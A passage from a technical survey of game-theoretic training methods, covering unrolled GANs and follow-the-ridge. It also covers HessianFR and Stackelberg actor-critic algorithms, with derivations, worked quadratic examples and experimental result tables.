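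The two remaining tests concern variety that is hard to spot by eye. One gave each digit a random colour and measured how far the generated colours were from the true distribution (0 means identical). One unrolled step made this distance worse at all three network sizes (0.050 against 0.034 without unrolling for the largest). Five steps improved it at every size. Ten steps gave the best result for the largest networks (0.025) but were no better than none for the smallest. Metz and colleagues suspect that a single step introduces oscillation. Error in the derivative of the discriminator's response may also be a cause. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies how this kind of error can grow over the first unrolled steps before it shrinks, even while the response itself steadily improves.

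The other test used a conventional GAN on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Samples looked much the same for any number of unrolling steps. To test coverage, the experimenters took a set of training images and searched for the generator input that best reproduced each one. The average squared error fell from 0.0231 without unrolling to 0.0181 with ten steps. The ten-step models gave the best match for 61% of the images, and the standard ones for under 1%. Distances between random pairs of samples also came closer to those in the data, so the gain looks real, though small.

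### Which loss, and at what cost

The steering term vanishes for large K only in a zero-sum game. The eight-cluster experiment was zero-sum, since the paper's appendix gives the generator the minimax loss, including the $\log D(x)$ term for real data. For the recurrent and CIFAR-10 models, the appendix says the generator minimises $\log D(G(z))$. Taken literally, that would train it to make images that look fake. The discriminator's printed loss also lacks a minus sign, so probably both signs were left out by mistake and these models used the usual non-saturating loss. The appendix doesn't state the loss for stacked MNIST.

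If that reading is right, the CIFAR-10 game was general-sum, and the explanation that unrolling approximates the true minimax objective strictly applies only to the clusters. The steering term that remains under this loss favoured an even split in the two-item GAN, which is consistent with the better coverage. But the test that blocked backpropagation used only the clusters, so these results don't show how much the steering term contributed on images.

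The computation and memory needed for each training step grow linearly with K. Memory grows because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every simulated step. *Learning Regularization Functionals for Inverse Problems* (2025) notes the same memory limit when this technique is used in image reconstruction. Metz and colleagues mention early success with simulating only one step and then exaggerating the change it makes to the gradient.

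### Later results on the same benchmarks

Other groups soon used unrolled GANs as a baseline, with mixed results. *VEEGAN* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2017) set K to 5, the value suggested in the reference code. VEEGAN itself adds a network that maps images back to the generator's random input, which exposes missing modes.

In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, the unrolled GAN covered an average of 7.6 clusters on a ring of eight, against 1 for a standard GAN. Only 35.6% of its samples landed within three standard deviations of a cluster, so it was covering the modes partly by scattering points between them. In a harder test, with ten clusters in 1,200 dimensions, it covered none. On stacked MNIST it reached 48.7 modes, compared with 99 for the standard GAN and 150 for their own method, and its CIFAR-10 reconstructions were the worst of the four methods. They also found it "a few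 orders of magnitude slower" than the rest. Five extra discriminator steps do not account for a gap that size, so the implementation probably contributed.

*PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) changes the discriminator's input and leaves the generator's update alone. The discriminator receives several samples at once, all real or all generated, and classifies them together. Four near-identical faces in one pack reveal a collapsed generator even if each face would pass as real on its own. Only the discriminator's input layer grows, so the method adds little computation. In the set-up of Srivastava and colleagues, packs of two were enough to reach all 1,000 modes in every trial.

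Lin and colleagues also repeated the original stacked MNIST experiment. With the small discriminator, packs of four covered 667 modes, against 327 for ten-step unrolling. With the larger one, the two methods were close. Packing covered 820 to 867 modes, depending on the pack size, and unrolling covered 817. The comparison is a little unfair to unrolling, because Lin and colleagues trained their models five times as long and copied the unrolling figures from the earlier paper. But longer training can't explain much of the gap for the small discriminator, since their standard GAN covered only 78.5 modes there.

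The standard GAN's score on this benchmark ranges from about 30 modes to all 1,000, depending on the networks. The packed discriminator had 747 parameters in the replication of the small-discriminator test and over four million in the other set-up, so results from one are weak evidence about the other. Still, packing matched or beat unrolling in both without forecasting the discriminator's next updates, because it lets the discriminator measure mode collapse.

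### When gradient steps cannot find the best response

Unrolling predicts the judge's next updates by simulating its training, so the simulated judge gets stuck wherever the real one would. *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (Li, Madry and colleagues, 2017) shows this with a simple model. The data are an equal mixture of two bell curves on a line, and the generator's only parameters are the centres of its own two bell curves. The discriminator picks two intervals of the line and labels points inside them real. With the best pair of intervals, the game's value measures the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixtures give to any event.

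They proved that if the discriminator plays its best response at every step, gradient descent on the generator converges to the data distribution from essentially any start in which the generator's two centres differ. They know of no earlier global convergence proof for a non-trivial GAN with a parametric generator.

Then they replaced the best response with gradient steps. For each point on a grid of starting centres, they tried 120 random discriminators, ran 3,000 iterations, and recorded how often the generator got close to the data. Training with the best-responding discriminator always succeeded unless the two centres began at the same place. Simultaneous gradient steps often failed, and five-step unrolling failed less often but still frequently.

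One cause is what Li and colleagues call discriminator collapse. Suppose one of the intervals lies entirely where the generator puts more probability than the data do. Each gradient step shrinks the interval, since a smaller one makes fewer mistakes there, until its width reaches zero. It then can't grow back, and it gives the generator no gradient. The best response would move the interval somewhere useful, but no sequence of small steps leads there. Simulating more steps from the same starting point would end in the same collapse, so a larger K does not prevent it.

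### Is a fully trained discriminator the judge one wants?

Unrolling approximates a fully trained discriminator, but Schäfer, Zheng and Anandkumar (2019) argue in *Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* that such a discriminator is a poor judge. The real data are a finite set of images, and a large network can learn to score exactly those images high and everything else low. It then separates real from generated images almost perfectly however good the generator is, so its loss does not distinguish a good generator from a bad one. The usual fix is to limit how sharply the score may change between similar images. This requires a measure of similarity, and the common choice, pixel-by-pixel distance, treats a tiny warp of a picture as a large change.

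They have evidence for the first half of this. They trained a GAN on MNIST until it made good images, then froze the generator and kept training the discriminator. The discriminator's loss dropped to nearly zero. On CIFAR-10 they took generators of varying quality and trained a new discriminator against each. All the discriminators ended up nearly perfect, but they learned more slowly against better generators, so only the speed of learning reflected the generator's quality.

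From this, Schäfer and colleagues conclude that GANs work because the discriminator never finishes training. Training both players together can keep them near generators whose flaws the discriminator learns to detect only slowly, and Schäfer and colleagues conjecture that people also hardly notice the flaws that are slow to learn. Such resting points exist, for example, in the game $x^2 + 10xy + y^2$, where $x$ minimises and $y$ maximises. For any fixed $x$, $y$ can increase its payoff without limit, so it has no best response. Yet simultaneous gradient steps converge to $(0, 0)$ when the step size is 0.09 for $x$ and 0.01 for $y$. If $x$ were instead a leader that anticipated $y$'s full response, its loss would be infinite everywhere, so it would have no basis for choosing one value over another.

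For unrolling, this means that K affects what the objective measures, as well as its accuracy and the compute it takes. With a moderate K, the objective roughly measures how much the discriminator can gain in a short time, which on this account tracks image quality, while with a very large K it measures the discriminator's eventual performance, which doesn't. The published experiments can't settle this because on images they use at most 10 steps, or 20 for the recurrent generator.

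The objection has less force against a judge that cannot memorise. The discriminator of Li and colleagues has only two intervals to place, and its best response guides the generator correctly. Regularised neural networks have also done better than the 2019 argument suggests they should. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) combines modern networks with a regularised loss that compares real and generated samples with each other. It proves that training converges locally, and its model surpasses StyleGAN2 on four image datasets, including stacked MNIST. These results show that a constrained judge can support stable training without lookahead. They do not fully justify training the discriminator to its optimum, because local convergence concerns small steps by both players near a solution.

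Schäfer and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses anticipation, called competitive gradient descent. Each update solves a small game around the current parameters, with a term for how the two players' moves interact. Both players plan for the other's next move, and neither leads. They took an existing GAN with a gradient penalty, dropped the penalty and trained it this way on CIFAR-10. It reached the highest inception score (an automatic rating of image quality and variety) of all the combinations they tried. Each update needs an iterative solution of a matrix inverse, so the method was significantly slower, by number of gradient computations, than a standard optimiser with spectral normalisation, another constraint on the discriminator. They expect LOLA to have a similar effect but did not test it. Their dispute is therefore over how many steps to anticipate, and the benefit they found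 from one step of mutual anticipation does not show that a hundred steps would help.

### Unrolling in recent adversarial training

Few recent systems seem to unroll their judge. *Unrolled Creative Adversarial Network For Generating Novel Musical Pieces* (Nag, 2025) does so for a small music generator, which is rewarded for pieces that the discriminator accepts as real music but cannot attribute to any known composer. Without unrolling, the generator's outputs were nearly identical after 20 epochs (passes through the training data). With K = 1 they varied more, and the novelty score rose from 0.013 to 0.043. That score is the error of a separate network trained to reconstruct real pieces, so it rises with any departure from the training music, and even noise would score well.

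The word "unrolled" can also describe a network whose design follows the steps of an iterative solver. The "unrolled adversarial regularizer" in *Transformer Causality Regularization for Dynamic Inverse Problems* (2026) pairs such a network, which reconstructs images from indirect measurements, with a discriminator trained in the ordinary alternating way.

Adversarial training has also been applied to language models. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) trains a language model on tasks with checkable answers and adds a discriminator that compares the model's correct answers with human-written ones. The discriminator trains alone for 20 steps before the language model starts to learn from it. After that, it trains on a mixture of recent and older samples, and it skips its update whenever its accuracy on the latest batch is above a threshold, so that it doesn't become too strong. These measures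 control how the discriminator learns, but they don't simulate its future updates.

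## Follow-the-ridge: adjusting the follower as the leader moves

Follow-the-ridge, which Wang and colleagues built around their small quadratic game, changes the judge's update and leaves the policy's gradient alone, whereas unrolling does the reverse. The policy takes its ordinary myopic step, and the judge's step gains an extra term that follows the resulting shift in the judge's best response. The name comes from picturing the shared objective as a landscape, where the follower's best response to each of the leader's choices is a high point and these points together form a ridge.

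### Local minimax points

Gradient methods only use information about the objective near the current parameters, so they can be expected to find at most a local version of a Stackelberg equilibrium. In a zero-sum game where the leader $x$ minimises $f$ and the follower $y$ maximises it, this is a local minimax point, a definition Wang and colleagues took from Jin and colleagues. A pair $(x^*, y^*)$ is a local minimax point if $y^*$ is a local maximum of $f(x^*, \cdot)$ and $x^*$ is a local minimum of $f(x, r(x))$, where $r(x)$ is the follower's best response near $y^*$.

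There is a test that uses only derivatives at the point. Both slopes must be zero, and two curvature conditions are enough to settle the matter:

$$\nabla^2_{yy} f \prec 0, \qquad \nabla^2_{xx} f - \nabla^2_{xy} f \left[\nabla^2_{yy} f\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{yx} f \succ 0.$$

The first condition means that $f$ curves downward in every direction the follower can move. The second means that $f$ curves upward for the leader once the follower's response is included. In the game $f = -3x^2 + 4xy - y^2$, these curvatures are −2 and 2, so $(0,0)$ satisfies both conditions. It is not a local Nash equilibrium, because the leader's curvature is −6 when the follower is held fixed. So a local minimax point need not be a local Nash equilibrium, although every local Nash equilibrium is a local minimax point.

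The difference matters for GANs. When the generator reproduces the data, the best discriminator gives every sample the same score. If that discriminator is held fixed, nothing the generator does changes the loss, so the loss has zero curvature in the generator's parameters. Zhang and colleagues show that under fairly mild assumptions the curvature becomes positive once the discriminator's response is included, so this is a strict local minimax point but not a strict Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues found that, in practice, GANs trained by simultaneous gradient steps sometimes settled at points of this kind, which were Stackelberg equilibria but not Nash equilibria, and that both networks performed well there.

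### Two ways for simultaneous steps to fail

One failure is already familiar. In the small game, simultaneous gradient steps move away from $(0,0)$, a genuine solution, at every step size. The opposite failure is to converge to something that is not a solution, and Wang and colleagues give an example that differs from the first only in two signs:

$$f(x, y) = 3x^2 + y^2 + 4xy.$$

The follower still maximises, but $f$ now curves upward in $y$. When $x = 0$, the follower's payoff is $y^2$, so $y = 0$ is its worst choice. The game has no solution, because for any $x$ the follower can raise $f$ without limit. Yet the update matrix for simultaneous steps of size $\eta$ has both eigenvalues equal to $1 - 2\eta$, and the steps converge to $(0,0)$.

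The leader holds the follower at the follower's own worst point by reacting fast enough to cancel its escape. From $(0, 1)$ with a step size of 0.1, the follower correctly climbs to 1.2, but the leader's slope at the starting point is 4, so $x$ drops to −0.4. A negative $x$ reduces the follower's slope, $4x + 2y$, and after a few more rounds that slope turns negative and $y$ starts to fall. If the leader were a policy and the follower its judge, training would appear to have converged with the judge at the parameters that fit its data worst.

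Wang and colleagues attribute both failures to the leader's step. In the first game, it pushes the pair off the ridge faster than the follower can climb back, and in the second, it pulls the pair toward a bad fixed point. The standard fix is to slow the leader until the follower's step dominates, which also slows training. Wang and colleagues instead cancel the effect of the leader's step.

### The corrected step

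The update is

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta_x \nabla_x f,$$

$$y \leftarrow y + \eta_y \nabla_y f + \eta_x \left[\nabla^2_{yy} f\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{yx} f \, \nabla_x f.$$

The last term is the only difference from ordinary training. It comes from the formula derived earlier for the judge's response. When the leader moves by a small amount, the best response moves by $-[\nabla^2_{yy} f]^{-1}\nabla^2_{yx} f$ times that amount. The leader moves by $-\eta_x \nabla_x f$, so the correction is the product of the two.

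In the first game, at $(1, 2)$ with both step sizes at 0.1, the leader's slope is 2, so $x$ goes to 0.8. The follower's slope is zero because it is already at its best response, so an ordinary update leaves $y$ at 2. The correction is $0.1 \times (-\tfrac{1}{2}) \times 4 \times 2 = -0.4$, which takes $y$ to 1.6. The new pair, $(0.8, 1.6)$, is still on the line $y = 2x$. The next step goes to $(0.64, 1.28)$, and later steps continue down the ridge to the solution.

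Off the ridge, the correction keeps the leader's step from increasing the follower's lag, and the ordinary gradient step shrinks it. In this game the lag, $y - 2x$, shrinks by a fifth at every step, whatever the leader does. In the second game, the distance from the line $y = -2x$, where the follower's payoff is lowest, grows by a fifth at every step, so follow-the-ridge leaves the false solution.

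The leader needs no steering term because, in a zero-sum game, that term is zero when the judge is at its best response, and the correction is meant to keep the judge close to that response.

### The theorem

Wang and colleagues prove that, with suitable step sizes, follow-the-ridge converges locally to local minimax points and only to them. More exactly, every strictly stable resting point is a local minimax point, and every local minimax point is a stable resting point. A resting point is strictly stable if the update shrinks any small displacement from it, which happens when all eigenvalues of the linearised update are smaller than 1 in absolute value.

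The proof is short once the follower's position is measured from the ridge. In those coordinates the leader's position has no effect on how the lag evolves, so the matrix of the linearised update is block-triangular and its eigenvalues are those of two separate blocks:

$$I + \eta_y \nabla^2_{yy} f \qquad \text{and} \qquad I - \eta_x \left(\nabla^2_{xx} f - \nabla^2_{xy} f \left[\nabla^2_{yy} f\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{yx} f\right).$$

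These contain the two curvatures in the test for a local minimax point. For small enough steps, the eigenvalues are below 1 exactly when both conditions hold. The required step size depends on the largest curvature. In the first game, any step sizes below 1 work, and when both are 0.5, a pair that starts on the ridge reaches $(0,0)$ in one step.

Both blocks are symmetric matrices, so all the eigenvalues are real. Complex eigenvalues make the parameters circle a solution as they approach it, and ordinary GAN training often needs tiny step sizes to keep the circling from growing. Real eigenvalues also make momentum usable. Momentum, a standard way to speed up training, adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, which tends to amplify circling. With momentum, the number of steps follow-the-ridge needs grows in proportion to the condition number (roughly, the ratio of the largest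 curvature to the smallest) instead of its square.

The theorem requires the judge's Hessian to be invertible, as the total derivative does. It does not establish where training goes from a distant starting point. It also treats the ridge as straight over the length of one step, which is exact for quadratic games and an approximation otherwise.

### General-sum games, and honesty

The game between a judge and its policy is usually not zero-sum, so Wang and colleagues give a second version in which the leader has a cost $f$ and the follower has its own cost $g$. The leader now descends the total derivative of $f$, including the steering term. The follower receives the same kind of correction for the leader's move, computed from the second derivatives of $g$. They prove that this version also converges locally to local Stackelberg equilibria and only to them.

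That is stronger than the result for a follower that takes plain gradient steps, where training can settle at points that are not equilibria. With plain steps, the follower's lag distorts the leader's gradient, and the leader's movement creates new lag. The correction removes the second effect.

Convergence to an equilibrium does not mean that the judge's scores there reflect true quality. Suppose the people who label a reward model's training data slightly prefer long answers. The reward model's best response gives a bonus for length, and a policy at the Stackelberg equilibrium writes long answers. Follow-the-ridge would converge to that point as readily as to any other, because the theorem depends only on the two cost functions, and neither includes true quality. In the general-sum version, the policy ends up where no small change would improve its score, including a change that works by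 altering the judge's training. The method does rule out resting points where the judge has not fitted its own labels, as in the second quadratic game. It does not correct errors in the labels or prevent the policy from gaining by influencing the judge's training.

Even in a GAN, where the global solution is the data distribution, a local minimax point only has to be optimal among nearby points. A large change to the discriminator's parameters could still improve it, as long as no small change does.

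### Correcting the leader instead

The main alternative puts the second derivatives into the leader's step. Fiez and colleagues first described this method in 2019 and developed it further in *Implicit Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2020). The leader descends the total derivative while the follower takes plain gradient steps, which Zhang and colleagues call total gradient descent-ascent. In their analysis, Fiez and colleagues also shrink the leader's learning rate over time relative to the follower's, because the leader's formula assumes that the follower is close to its best response.

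For zero-sum games the two methods are mirror images. Zhang and colleagues observe that each multiplies the ordinary gradient update by a matrix, and that one matrix is the transpose of the other. Near a strict local minimax point the two therefore have the same eigenvalues and, in the long run, the same speed. The small game shows how the paths differ. Both methods start here from $(1, 0)$ with all step sizes at 0.1:

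| Step | Follow-the-ridge: $x$ | Follow-the-ridge: lag | Total gradient: $x$ | Total gradient: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | −1.60 | 0.80 | −1.20 |
| 3 | 2.05 | −1.02 | 0.51 | −0.26 |
| 5 | 1.97 | −0.66 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 1.18 | −0.21 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

With the total gradient, the leader moves straight toward 0 and the follower lags behind. With follow-the-ridge, the follower steadily catches up, but until it does, the leader follows a misleading myopic slope and at first moves the wrong way. Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in small GANs that learned a single bell curve, where the generator converged faster with total gradient descent-ascent and the discriminator converged faster with follow-the-ridge.

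So the choice depends partly on which player one expects to be well trained at the start. A policy paired with a badly undertrained judge would do better with the total gradient, at least in a game as simple as this one.

Both methods need the inverse of the judge's Hessian multiplied by a vector. Wang et al. and Zhang et al. both use conjugate gradient to find this product without computing the inverse itself. Conjugate gradient is an iterative solver that needs only Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as much computation as two ordinary gradients. Unlike unrolling, it uses no more memory as the number of iterations grows.

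### What happened on GANs

Wang and colleagues first trained a GAN on numbers drawn from three narrow bell curves centred at −4, 0 and 4. They used the original zero-sum loss, two small networks, and a slight penalty on the discriminator's parameters to keep its Hessian invertible. Simultaneous gradient steps missed part of the data, as did extragradient, in which both players take a trial step and then update using the gradients found there. Consensus optimisation, which penalises large gradients, recovered all three curves but had not converged after 50,000 iterations. Follow-the-ridge also recovered all three, and the discriminator's output became flat while both players' gradients shrank to almost nothing. It recovered all three again when it started from networks that ordinary training had left missing one of the curves.

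The gradient can also vanish at a bad resting point, as the second quadratic game shows. They therefore computed the leading eigenvalues of the two curvature matrices at the end of training, and the signs matched those of a local minimax point. This is the most direct evidence that the theorem describes the behavior of real networks, though the two tested were tiny.

Follow-the-ridge took 500,000 iterations to converge on its own and 50,000 with RMSprop, a standard optimiser that rescales each parameter's gradient. Also adding momentum of 0.9, another standard technique, reduced this to below 10,000.

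Follow-the-ridge did less well on images. On MNIST digits restricted to 0s and 1s, with 512 units in each hidden layer and 100,000 iterations, the gradients fell much faster than under simultaneous steps but did not reach zero, and the generated digits looked no better. Wang and colleagues suspect that their networks could not represent the data exactly. Because a neural network's curvature can change within a single step, their program also checks how well the quadratic approximation predicted the change in the discriminator's gradient, and drops the correction if the prediction was worse than no prediction at all.

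Fiez and colleagues report that updating the leader with the total gradient removed the cycling that simultaneous steps produced, and often reached a satisfactory generator quickly at learning rates where simultaneous steps kept cycling.

Zhang and colleagues got less favorable results with follow-the-ridge and total gradient descent-ascent. They started each method from networks already trained by ordinary steps. On a mixture of eight Gaussians in the plane, the gradients fell very slowly, if at all, under both methods. On the same 0-and-1 subset of MNIST, neither converged well. An epoch took 6.22 seconds with follow-the-ridge and 6.08 with total gradient descent-ascent, against 2.78 for ordinary training with 20 discriminator steps per generator step.

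They attribute the slowness to ill-conditioning. The largest curvature of the discriminator's loss limits the step size, so the parameters hardly move in the directions with the smallest curvature. In one of their examples, a GAN that learns the spread of a two-dimensional bell curve, the discriminator's condition number exceeds 10,000. At that ratio, halving the error takes about 3,500 steps even with the best fixed step size. The theorem of Wang and colleagues still holds in such a case, but convergence may be too slow to be useful.

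### Adding a Newton step

Zhang and colleagues fix this by giving the follower a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature so that the follower converges at the same rate in flat and steep directions. The leader takes a plain gradient step, then the follower takes a full Newton step from its old position. Near a solution, one such step is as good as retraining the follower to completion. Their method, GD-Newton, converged much faster than follow-the-ridge in the same tests and took 4.46 seconds per epoch. But it works only when training starts close to a solution, so they recommend it for fine-tuning.

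Gao, Liu and colleagues (2022) combined the two ideas in *HessianFR*. Each follower update adds an ordinary gradient step, a fraction of a Newton step and the ridge correction. With the Newton fraction at zero this is follow-the-ridge, and with a full Newton step and no gradient step it is approximately GD-Newton. The local guarantee carries over, but it is weaker when each step uses only a random batch of data. In that case, if training starts close enough to a solution and the batches are large enough, it ends, with high probability, within a distance of that solution that depends on the sampling error.

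They also tried approximating the inverse Hessian with a single number estimated from the last change in the discriminator's gradient, which takes much less computation. The table gives results after at most 100,000 iterations with larger networks (ResNets) on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. The score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of an image classifier's representations of generated and real images. Lower is better. Times are in seconds per 100 iterations.

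| Method | CIFAR-10 FID | Time | CelebA FID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five discriminator steps per generator step | 23.48 | 44.8 | 19.34 | 98.7 |
| Extragradient | 25.38 | 29.3 | 24.45 | 68.8 |
| Follow-the-ridge, single number | 22.42 | 38.4 | 13.32 | 80.4 |
| Follow-the-ridge, one conjugate-gradient iteration | 19.68 | 88.7 | 11.41 | 174.2 |
| HessianFR, single number | 20.83 | 38.4 | 12.34 | 80.4 |
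| HessianFR, one conjugate-gradient iteration | 18.12 | 88.7 | 10.99 | 174.2 |

On CelebA, most of the improvement comes from the ridge correction, and the Newton step contributes at most about one point. The single-number version takes less computation than the usual five discriminator steps and still cuts the CelebA score by a third. The theorem probably doesn't explain this, because one number cannot describe the curvature of a network with many parameters, so the discriminator no longer tracks its ridge in any precise sense. A rough push in a useful direction seems to be enough. More accuracy did not help on MNIST, where five conjugate-gradient iterations scored 4.68 against 4.65 for one and took twice as long. Gao and colleagues attribute this to noise from random batches.

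The gains were much smaller on easier tasks. On MNIST every method scored between 4.65 and 5.04, and with a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10 the ridge methods scored only one or two points better than ordinary training. The table reports one score per setting, so differences of that size may be due to chance. All the image experiments limit how sharply the discriminator's score can change, which partly answers the objection by Schäfer and colleagues that a fully trained discriminator makes a poor judge.

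*Generative modeling using evolved quantum Boltzmann machines* (Wilde, 2025) later extended the method beyond ordinary neural networks. It proposes follow-the-ridge, HessianFR and two first-order methods for training a model that generates samples by measuring a quantum state. A classical neural network acts as the judge, and its best response measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's. The quantum computer estimates the mixed second derivatives, and an ordinary computer inverts the judge's Hessian. According to Wilde, the ridge methods are guaranteed to converge locally to local minimax points, but they need more runs of the quantum circuit and more classical computation than the first-order methods. Wilde also proposes a simpler judge that is linear in its parameters and has a quadratic penalty. Its best response is unique and its Hessian is always invertible, so it meets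 by design the assumption that neural-network judges violate.

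## Stackelberg actor-critic methods

An actor and its critic play a general-sum game, so even when the critic is fully trained, the actor's total derivative includes a steering term, which accounts for how the actor's update changes the critic. Zheng and colleagues made the actor the leader, so it follows the total derivative, while the critic takes ordinary gradient steps on its own loss. This change works with almost any actor-critic algorithm, and they applied it to three.

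### The algorithm

In each round, the actor collects new experience or the program draws some from storage. The actor's parameters $\theta$ then move by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left( \nabla_\theta J - \left(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L\right)^\top \left[\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L + \lambda I\right]^{-1} \nabla_\phi J \right),$$

where $J$ is the critic's average estimate for the actor's actions, $L$ is the critic's average squared error and $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters. The critic takes $m$ gradient steps on $L$, continuing from its previous parameters. Zheng and colleagues call these steps "unrolling", but no gradient passes through them as it would in an unrolled GAN. They only keep the critic near its best response, as the formula assumes.

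The constant $\lambda$ is the damping. A critic network's loss is almost flat in many directions, and dividing by a curvature near zero would produce very large steps. Adding $\lambda$ to every curvature prevents this but shrinks the steering term, leaving a fraction $h/(h+\lambda)$ of it in a direction with curvature $h$. The actor's gradient is therefore the full total derivative when $\lambda = 0$ and approaches the myopic gradient as $\lambda$ grows. Zheng and colleagues used $\lambda = 0$ on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and $\lambda = 500$ on simulated robots. If 500 is far above most of the critic's curvatures, the inverse matrix is close to 1/500 times the identity, and the actor's update is nearly the one in LOLA with an anticipated critic step of size 0.002.

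The program computes the inverse with ten conjugate-gradient iterations, so one actor update takes about as much computation as 15 ordinary gradients. Total training time only roughly doubled, because simulating the environment takes most of the time in reinforcement learning.

### How the actor affects the critic's labels

In a GAN, backpropagating through the generated samples gives the mixed second derivative, $\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L$. But in actor-critic methods, the actor affects the critic's labels through the environment, which a program usually cannot differentiate.

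Zheng and colleagues get around this with an additional policy-gradient theorem. Let $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ be the probability that the actor takes action $a$ in state $s$, $Q_\phi(s,a)$ the critic's estimate of the return that follows, $Q^\pi(s,a)$ the true expected return and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. For a sequence of states and actions that starts with $(s_0, a_0)$,

$$\nabla_\theta L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_0|s_0)\,(Q_\phi - Q^\pi)^2 + 2\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma^t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)\,(Q^\pi - Q_\phi)\,Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

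where $Q_\phi$ and $Q^\pi$ without arguments refer to $(s_0, a_0)$. (The theorem as printed lacks the factor of 2, which appears in the steps of its proof.) The program can estimate every factor from sampled experience. It then differentiates once more, in $\phi$, to get the mixed derivative.

The squared error appears because changing the actor changes how often the critic trains on each action. The sum over later steps appears because the actor's later behaviour changes the return, and so the label, for the first action. If the critic is exactly right, only the change in labels contributes to the mixed derivative.

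The other two algorithms are off-policy, so they learn from a stored buffer of past experience. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) trains an actor that always picks the same action in a given state. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for random behaviour and uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Both bootstrap their labels by adding the observed reward to a target network's estimate for the actor's next action. The target network is a slowly updated copy of the critic. A program can differentiate these labels directly, so these versions do not need the theorem.

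### A one-step problem

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the method with a one-step problem small enough to solve by hand. The actor picks a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1 and receives the reward $-\theta^2/5$, so the best choice is 0. The critic estimates the reward as $w\theta$, where $w$ is its only parameter. It trains only on the actor's current choice, so its loss is $(w\theta + \theta^2/5)^2$.

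For any $\theta$ other than 0, the loss is zero at $w = -\theta/5$, where the critic's estimate, $-\theta^2/5$, equals the reward. But the actor's myopic gradient, the slope of $w\theta$ with $w$ held fixed, is $w = -\theta/5$, only half the reward's slope of $-2\theta/5$.

The steering term supplies the other half. At the fitted critic, the mixed second derivative of the loss is $2\theta^2/5$ and the curvature in $w$ is $2\theta^2$, so $w$ falls by 1/5 for each unit that $\theta$ rises. The objective $w\theta$ changes by $\theta$ for each unit of $w$. Multiplying the two gives $-\theta/5$, and the total derivative is

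$$-\frac{\theta}{5} - \frac{\theta}{5} = -\frac{2\theta}{5}.$$

The match is exact because the retrained critic's estimate equals the true reward for every nonzero $\theta$. The actor therefore maximises the true reward by maximising that estimate.

Away from the fitted critic the match breaks down. In general the total derivative here is $-w - 3\theta/5$. At $\theta = 1$, where the slope of the reward is −0.4, it depends on $w$ like this:

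| Critic's $w$ | Myopic gradient | Steering term | Total derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| −0.2 (fitted) | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| −0.8 | −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

When the critic is undertrained, at $w = 0.2$, the myopic actor moves away from the best choice and the anticipating actor moves toward it. When the critic is much too steep, at $w = -0.8$, the anticipating actor moves away from the best choice. Errors in $w$ enter the total derivative with their sign reversed but do not cancel, so anticipation helps reliably only when the critic is close to its best response.

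When Zheng and colleagues simulated the myopic updates, the pair circled the solution many times before settling. If both players take tiny steps of equal size, their updates combine into the equation

$$\ddot\theta = -\tfrac{2}{5}\theta^3 - 2\theta^2\dot\theta,$$

which describes a spring with friction, where the dots stand for rates of change over training time. The friction coefficient, $2\theta^2$, is the curvature of the critic's loss. It fades as $\theta$ approaches 0, so each swing past the solution dies out more slowly than the one before. Following the total derivative eliminated the circling. When the actor's objective included a bonus for randomness, as in SAC, both kinds of update converged quickly and looked much alike.

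The same vanishing curvature makes damping necessary. At $\theta = 0$ the critic's estimate is 0 for every $w$, so every $w$ fits equally well and the formula for the critic's response becomes 0/0. Damping multiplies the steering term at a fitted critic by $2\theta^2/(2\theta^2 + \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, half of the term remains at $\theta = 0.5$ and about 4% at $\theta = 0.1$, so the update is almost myopic again near the solution. Some damping still sped up convergence in the simulation.

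Zheng and colleagues also prove that their updates, when started near a stable local Stackelberg equilibrium, converge to it if the actor's learning rate shrinks relative to the critic's and the gradient estimates are unbiased. The theorem requires the critic's loss to curve strictly upward at the equilibrium, so it does not cover their own example. Unbiased estimates are also hard to get, because the steering term multiplies several averages, and computing them from the same sample introduces bias. Drawing independent samples would require resetting the simulator, and in practice Zheng and colleagues used an approximation.

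### What happened in the experiments

Zheng and colleagues compared each algorithm with its Stackelberg version on standard simulated control tasks, using the same networks and settings for both. In the on-policy version, which learns only from the current actor's experience, the actor was the leader. For DDPG and SAC, they tried both the actor and the critic as leader, since an off-policy critic does not simply evaluate the current actor.

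| Base algorithm | Actor leads | Critic leads |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy actor-critic | best on every task when the critic takes several steps per round | not tried |
| DDPG | clearly better than DDPG on every task | better overall than DDPG, except on the walking robot Walker2d |
| SAC | equal to SAC or better, by a smaller margin | worse than with the actor leading |

On CartPole, the anticipating actor with one critic step per round did better than the ordinary actor with 80. It also needed less computation, since an actor update equivalent to about 15 gradients replaced 79 critic steps. This is the paper's clearest sign that the steering term contributes something a better-trained critic does not. However, CartPole is one of the easiest tasks, and the only one where the steering term was used without damping.

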